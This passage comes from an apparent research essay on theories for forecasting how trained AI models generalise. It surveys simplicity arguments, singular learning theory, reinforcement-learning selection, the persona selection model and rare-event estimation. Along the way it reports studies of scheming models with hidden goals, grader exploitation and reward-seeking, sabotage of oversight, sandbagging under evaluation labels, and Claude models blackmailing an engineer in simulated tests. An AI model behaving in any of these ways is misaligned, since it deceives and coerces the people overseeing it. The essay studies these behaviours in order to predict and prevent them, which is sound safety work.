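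Guarantees based on the training examples alone are weaker still, because training could have picked any of a huge number of networks. The standard version adds the logarithm of that number to $\ln(1/\delta)$. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, that number is $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$. With 50,000 training examples, the square root comes to about 15, which is no help because an error rate cannot exceed 1. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 training pictures random labels, and standard image networks still learned every label. A theory that considers only what a network *could* learn therefore cannot explain why the same networks generalise when trained on real labels.

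### Simplicity

One way to improve the guarantee is to count the bits needed to describe the particular network that training produced. If the description takes $K$ bits, $K \ln 2$ replaces the logarithm of the number of possible networks. If someone could compress the million-weight network to 10,000 bits, the square root would fall from 15 to about 0.26. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, but the guarantee still covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples.

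Simplicity is a more promising explanation of which solution training reaches. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave random weights to a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. About $3 \times 10^{38}$ functions assign a yes or no to every combination of these inputs, so drawing them with equal probability would almost never produce the same one twice. The network produced some simple functions repeatedly, and a function's probability fell steeply as its complexity rose. Arvan's inference from the number of misaligned functions to their probability therefore fails for this network even before training.

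A forecaster might try to apply the same rule to goals, giving each solution a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed an argument of this kind in a 2023 report on scheming. A schemer's goal can be very simple, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well during training. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out that it should behave well.

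Small changes in description length can reverse the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest rule takes 110 bits to describe, and a hidden goal takes 80 bits plus 20 for the extra reasoning. The hidden goal is 10 bits shorter in total, which makes it about 1,000 times as probable. If the extra reasoning takes 40 bits, the honest rule is about 1,000 times as probable instead. A 20-bit error therefore changes the odds by a factor of about a million, and nobody can measure the description length of a goal nearly that accurately.

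The length also depends on the language of the description, as Goodman's "grue" illustrates. Switching programming languages changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for very long descriptions, but the fixed number could easily be larger than the difference between the description lengths of two goals. A forecaster needs to know what is simple *for the network*, given how it receives its inputs and how its training works.

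In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 training pipelines, in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence, and observed the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive generalisation, which is consistent with the behaviour of the agents that followed colour. But to forecast behaviour, researchers would have to measure salience before training, because otherwise "salient" may only mean "the feature the agent turned out to follow". They could use interpretability methods to do this, for example by recording how strongly a network's activations already respond to colour and to shape when training begins.

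### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces description length with a quantity that belongs to the network. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. If a neuron's output has no effect on the rest of the network, for example, the weights leading into that neuron can take any value. A solution whose weights can change in many such ways takes up more of the space of possible weights than one whose weights must all be exact.

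The theory measures this with the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of weights around a solution whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's own, then $V(\varepsilon)$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ for small $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by about 1,000 if $\lambda$ is 10, and by about $10^{15}$ if $\lambda$ is 50. A solution with a low $\lambda$ is therefore simple in the sense that its weights need little precision.

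Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which a learner gives every setting of the weights a probability according to how well it fits the data. The total probability near a solution is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss, and the logarithm is natural. The learner favours the solution with the lower free energy. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.012 and a $\lambda$ of 10, while another has a lower loss of 0.010 but a $\lambda$ of 50.

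| Training examples | Free energy of the simpler solution | Free energy of the more accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 212 | 561 |
| 250,000 | 3,124 | 3,121 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,138 | 10,691 |

The preference switches at just under 250,000 examples, because the loss is multiplied by $n$ and $\lambda$ only by $\log n$. The switch is abrupt. At 240,000 examples the odds favour the simpler solution by more than five million to one, and at 260,000 they favour the more accurate one by more than a billion to one.

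Suppose the simpler solution is to do the task as intended, and the more accurate one is to exploit the grader. A developer who examined the model after 200,000 examples would find it well behaved, but could not tell from its behaviour, or even from a correct reading of its activations, that it would exploit the grader after 300,000. If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the theory predicts that an ideal Bayesian learner will favour the one with the lower $\lambda$, however much data there is.

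*You Are What You Eat*, co-written by researchers from Timaeus, an organisation that applies this theory to AI safety, makes the case for the theory. It argues that most current alignment techniques change the training data, and so affect a model's structure and generalisation only indirectly. If data can favour a simpler but less accurate solution, a developer who adds examples of good behaviour could get a model that has learned an approximation of that behaviour. The model would do nearly as well on those examples but might go wrong elsewhere.

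Real training follows a single path from a random start rather than computing probabilities over all possible weights, so it may get stuck in a region to which the theory assigns low probability. So $\lambda$ is a better guide to the direction in which training tends to move than to where a given run will end. The theory also does not identify how a solution behaves, since two solutions can have the same loss and the same $\lambda$ even though one is honest and the other is not.

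Researchers can at least estimate $\lambda$, by making small random changes to a trained network's weights and recording how much the loss rises. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues did this repeatedly over the training of a small two-layer language model. Changes in the estimate divided the training into stages, several of which matched changes in what the model had learned. It first learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, and then how to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The researchers could tell from the estimate that something had changed, but they had to examine the model's behaviour and look for internal components they already knew about to find out what it was. They were also describing a run that had already taken place, and a two-layer model has no goals to discover.

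### Selection during reinforcement learning

The theories of simplicity and free energy treat training as a search for functions that fit a set of data. In reinforcement learning the model produces the data itself, and rewards make some of its habits more common. A textbook model of selection shows how this can be quantified. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's attempts show some trait, and those attempts earn an average reward of $r_1$, while the rest earn $r_0$. Each training step changes the odds to

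$$\frac{p'}{1 - p'} = \frac{p}{1 - p}\; e^{\eta (r_1 - r_0)}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. If 1% of attempts show the trait at first, $\eta$ is 1, and attempts with the trait earn 0.05 more on average, about half of all attempts will show it after 92 steps. A developer could measure the difference in reward early on and predict the rest of the curve. Where the text does not reveal a trait, such as silently thinking about the grader, a probe could identify the attempts that have it.

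Real models complicate this picture because a trait can become more common without being rewarded. Graders of programming tasks don't reward sabotage of oversight, yet Wang and colleagues found more of it in a model they had trained to cheat on such tasks. A theory of selection therefore has to distinguish the traits that training rewards from those that only share some mechanisms with them.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This formal framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it across different reinforcement learning pipelines. They want to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits, so that developers can remove those pressures instead of only correcting the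 behaviour that results. They also hope that measurements will help settle disputes that have so far relied mainly on qualitative arguments.

This addresses a gap in the other theories, which have little to do with rewards. It would be most useful to a developer deciding which part of a training run to change. To forecast with it, the developer would also need to estimate the pressures before the run begins and know how a trait that spreads on training tasks will appear outside them. Someone must also define the trait first, as with persona vectors.

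#### When thinking about reward pays

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study a trait that worries safety researchers, the tendency to reason about what the grader will reward. An AI system can earn rewards this way or by doing each task well. Reasoning about the grader may be rare at first, but it can help in every environment, unlike a habit suited to only one.

A simplified calculation shows why the variety of training environments might matter. Suppose each environment has its own specific habit, which appears in 10% of attempts there, while reward-seeking reasoning appears in 0.1% of attempts in every environment. If training strengthens each in proportion to how often it succeeds, reward-seeking gets as much reinforcement as any one habit once there are 100 environments. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, this takes 1,000 environments. *Physics of RL* reports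 the same kind of trade-off in its own model, where sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate however unlikely it is initially. The boundary beyond which it dominates is close to a straight line when its initial likelihood and the diversity of training are plotted on logarithmic scales.

A forecaster could use this kind of result, since a developer knows how many environments a training run contains. The forecaster would have to estimate the other input, how likely the model is to reason about rewards before training, from the model's outputs or from internal measurements. The calculation is still a toy model, and it assumes that a language model's habits in different environments are more separate than they are.

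Testing such a forecast requires recognising a reward-seeker, which can be hard because its outputs in training may be exactly what the developer wanted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to that of a classifier that appeared to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. They took versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and trained each on made-up documents about what its grader favours and what another authority, such as users or the law, favours. When the two conflict, the model's behaviour indicates which one it is trying to satisfy.

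The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Either the two models' training differs in some important way, or the original effect is less general than it seemed. A theory that met the fourth requirement would have predicted which models should show the effect.

### Predicting the character

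The most practical theory at present for language models in ordinary use explains their behaviour by the traits of a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, sets out this idea, which many others had discussed before. On this account, a language model first learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and the model's behaviour then follows largely from that character's traits. Training the model on a particular answer to a question should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

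The reasoning resembles Bayes' theorem. For a character $c$, a question $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c)$$

Suppose the Assistant has a 98% probability of being careful, 1.5% of being careless and 0.5% of being malicious. Suppose also that a careful Assistant would insert an unrequested security hole 1% of the time, a careless one 30% and a malicious one 50%. After one insecure example, the probabilities become about 58%, 27% and 15%, and after a second, about 4%, 50% and 46%. If the user had asked for the security hole, all three characters would have supplied it, so the probabilities would not have changed. This is how Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain inoculation prompting.

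The same reasoning explains some stranger results. In one experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38. A person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the training would make the Assistant more like such a person. In another, researchers trained a model only on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had been trained on no examples of Pangolin doing so.

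Few other theories predict behaviour on inputs that have nothing in common with the training data. A simplicity argument gives no reason to connect birds with the number of American states, but anyone who imagines the character can see the connection. However, the predictions are rarely precise. In the calculation above, further examples would make the malicious character increasingly probable relative to the careless one, but only because of the invented figures of 50% and 30%. If the two figures were reversed, the theory would predict the careless character instead.

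*A Case for Model Persona Research* suggests a way to make the idea easier to measure. It defines personas loosely as bundles of correlated tendencies, which need not resemble any human character. If people who write one kind of text also tend to write another, a model that learns from their writing may link the two. Researchers could then estimate these links from the text before training the model further, instead of relying on intuitions about villains.

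#### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research can test whether characters play the role this theory gives them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a model before its assistant training usually still work well afterwards, which suggests that the later training mostly reuses existing features. Marks, Lindsey and Olah also cite features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that activate strongly on text in which people show those traits. When researchers add these features to the model's activations, the Assistant shows the same traits, which is better evidence than the features' labels alone.

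Other internal evidence is less favourable to the theory. If a single evil character were responsible, training on bad medical advice and on insecure code should have produced similar directions, but Li and colleagues found unrelated ones. Defenders of the theory could reasonably reply that the two datasets favour different bad characters, but if they can add a new character after every surprising result, the theory excludes very little.

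Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. On one view, the network is a neutral simulator with no aims beyond those of its characters. On another, it has its own aims and plays the Assistant only when doing so serves them, so an auditor who predicted its behaviour from the Assistant's personality would be badly wrong. Such predictions may also become less accurate. Anthropic raises the possibility that longer and more intensive later training will make models less like characters, and points out that such training already increased substantially during 2025.

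### Values that carry over

Developers have begun to use ideas about character to improve a model's behaviour in situations that its training did not cover. These attempts also test the theory, because developers start with an expectation about how training on one kind of material will affect the model's behaviour on another.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in simulated scenarios. They considered three explanations: that training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that it had spread from unrelated training, or that safety training had left a gap. They came to favour the last explanation. Most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved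 as an AI in such a story would. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

They then compared several kinds of training data, using the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests that tempt the model to do harm:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
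| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |

The examples in the second row showed exactly the behaviour the researchers wanted, in situations much like the tests, but had only a modest effect. Adding reasons helped more. A third kind of data worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, even though it looked nothing like the tests. In these conversations, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out its intended values, the rate rose to 19%.

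In another experiment, training on documents about this constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement from such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results fit the persona selection model, in which advice and stories are evidence about the Assistant's character. They also fit the simpler explanation that models learn a principle better when someone states it. To tell the two apart, researchers could train a model on equally good advice from a character that is clearly not the Assistant. If the Assistant improved just as much, its character would matter less than the persona selection model implies.

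The study also compares two models that pass the same test but generalise differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial scenarios similar to the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them, scored 0%. Yet Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training data. The models also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but an evaluator who saw only the blackmail scores would have had no reason to prefer either model. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on something close to a test can hide a problem without removing it.

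The researchers had no theory that would have ranked these methods in advance. They describe several of the results as surprising and acknowledge that they do not fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than chats do, which they say limits their ability to predict how the methods will work in new settings. Their comparisons relied on the models' behaviour and did not use interpretability. Interpretability could help by showing whether training on the advice and training on the stories strengthen the same representations, and whether those representations are active when the model declines to blackmail someone.

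OpenAI has also found evidence that good traits can spread. It used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations about health, law, education and other subjects, and the model improved on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data, because OpenAI's are not public. In GPT-OSS-20B, the traits carried over to new subjects, and the model became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effects were much weaker in two other models. They suspect that their data were not good enough to teach those models much, or that newer models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but they were offered after the results were known.

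#### Traits that survive filtering

It has been just as hard to predict what will remove a bad trait. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), by two members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studies a version of Gemini trained only on example answers, without reinforcement learning. The model had three unwelcome traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. As with Olmo, deleting the examples that showed a trait often failed to remove it.

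They traced the confusion about dates and the blackmail largely to the "teacher", the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. One possible reason is that the remaining examples still carried traces of the first teacher's character. Deleting a few examples removes only some of the evidence for that character, while new answers add evidence for a different one. This is only one interpretation, and the persona selection model is one of seven hypotheses that Engels and Nanda discuss. They say they do not yet know which examples, or which of their properties, pass on the traits that survive filtering.

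Knowing which model wrote the data would have helped a forecaster more than reading it, as with the number sequences that passed on a preference for cats. But for a developer with data from many teacher models, a theory would also have to predict which of a teacher's traits will carry over and how many examples that takes.

### Estimating what almost never happens

Forecasting how often an existing model will do something very rare does not require a theory of training. Suppose a model behaves disastrously on one input in a billion. A developer who tests it on a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing this happen, but if the model answers a billion questions a day, it will happen about once a day.

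Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small language models and a precise description of the possible inputs, with the output of one particular word fragment as a harmless stand-in for disaster. They compared two ways of estimating the probability of that output without waiting for it to occur.

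Importance sampling concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause the event and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of input $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability with which the researchers choose it, then

$$P(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{event}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Suppose disasters happen only when the input contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one input in ten million, and that inputs with the phrase cause a disaster 1% of the time. A researcher who tests 10,000 inputs with the phrase will see about 100 disasters, and can multiply 1% by one in ten million to get the correct overall rate of one in a billion. But the researcher has to find the phrase first. If the search misses it, the estimate will be far too low, and the researcher won't be able to tell from the results.

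The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a simple probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how often they would be extreme enough to cause the event. It does not need an example of the event. For instance, if the event happens when a score exceeds 0, and the score follows a bell curve with average −6 and standard deviation 1, the probability is about one in a billion.

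In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both were better than ordinary random sampling. Extrapolation uses internal evidence more directly, but it depends on extreme cases following the same pattern as ordinary ones. It would have failed on the models with the 2024 trigger, because a curve fitted to their ordinary activations would not have predicted the separate cluster that the trigger produced.

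If these methods can be made to work on large models, they could supply the numerical probabilities that most other candidates lack. However, each probability would apply only to a particular range of inputs. Someone would have to describe the inputs that a model would receive if it controlled critical infrastructure, and an error in that description would carry over into the estimate. The centre's longer-term aim is to derive such estimates from an explanation of how the network's parts produce its outputs. This would require a more complete explanation than labelling features does, because leaving out an important mechanism could give the wrong probability.

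### Predicting without a theory

People can often predict things that they cannot explain, and a machine might learn to predict a language model's behaviour in the same way. Transluce plans to train an oversight system to do this, using experiments on another model. In Steinhardt's description, a program gives that model a new prompt, steers its activations or fine-tunes it, and then records its activations or answers. The oversight system learns to predict any of the program's results from the others.

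One of his examples tests for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. A program has a model do a set of tasks twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation. Another model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10, and the program records whether the average rating falls by more than 1.5 points when the label is present. The predictor can then look for kinds of task where such a drop is likely, and a person can run the program to check.

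Steinhardt argues that, with this method, training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running a program always gives its true result. But the result may not mean what its name suggests. Ratings might fall because the label distracts the model, or because the judge prefers a different style, and neither would be sandbagging. An auditor could then draw the wrong conclusion from a correct prediction of the program's output. The problem of true labels remains, although a few lines of code are easier to argue about than the name of a feature.

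A program could fine-tune copies of a model on thousands of datasets and record how each copy behaves. A predictor trained on those results might then forecast what the model would do after training on a new dataset. If that worked, developers could answer the most practical question about generalisation without knowing why the answer was right.

They would need some reason to trust the answer when it concerned a new kind of case, since the predictor is itself a trained network that has to generalise. A high score on randomly chosen experiments would not be enough, because these resemble the ones it learned from. A better test is to withhold whole kinds of situation. Suppose researchers withhold 20 kinds, run 1,000 experiments on each, and find that the predictor is reliable on all 20. They have 20,000 results but only 20 independent trials of whether it can handle a new kind. The highest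 failure rate $f$ that is compatible with this record at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1 - f)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad f \approx 0.14$$

So the predictor might still fail on about one in seven new kinds of situation. Even this figure assumes that the new kinds are comparable to the 20 the researchers thought of.

Interpretability could make the predictor more trustworthy. Researchers could give it activations as additional data, which might help it distinguish models that behave alike. They could also test the reason for a prediction. If the prediction is that a model will cheat in a new environment because it cheated in a similar one, they can check whether the same internal states appear in both and whether suppressing them stops the cheating.

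A wrong prediction does little harm when a person can run the program, because running it will expose the error. Nobody can safely run that check for Arvan's example of a model with power over humanity. If developers had checked a prediction only in a simulation, they would want internal evidence that the model represented the simulation as real before trusting the prediction.
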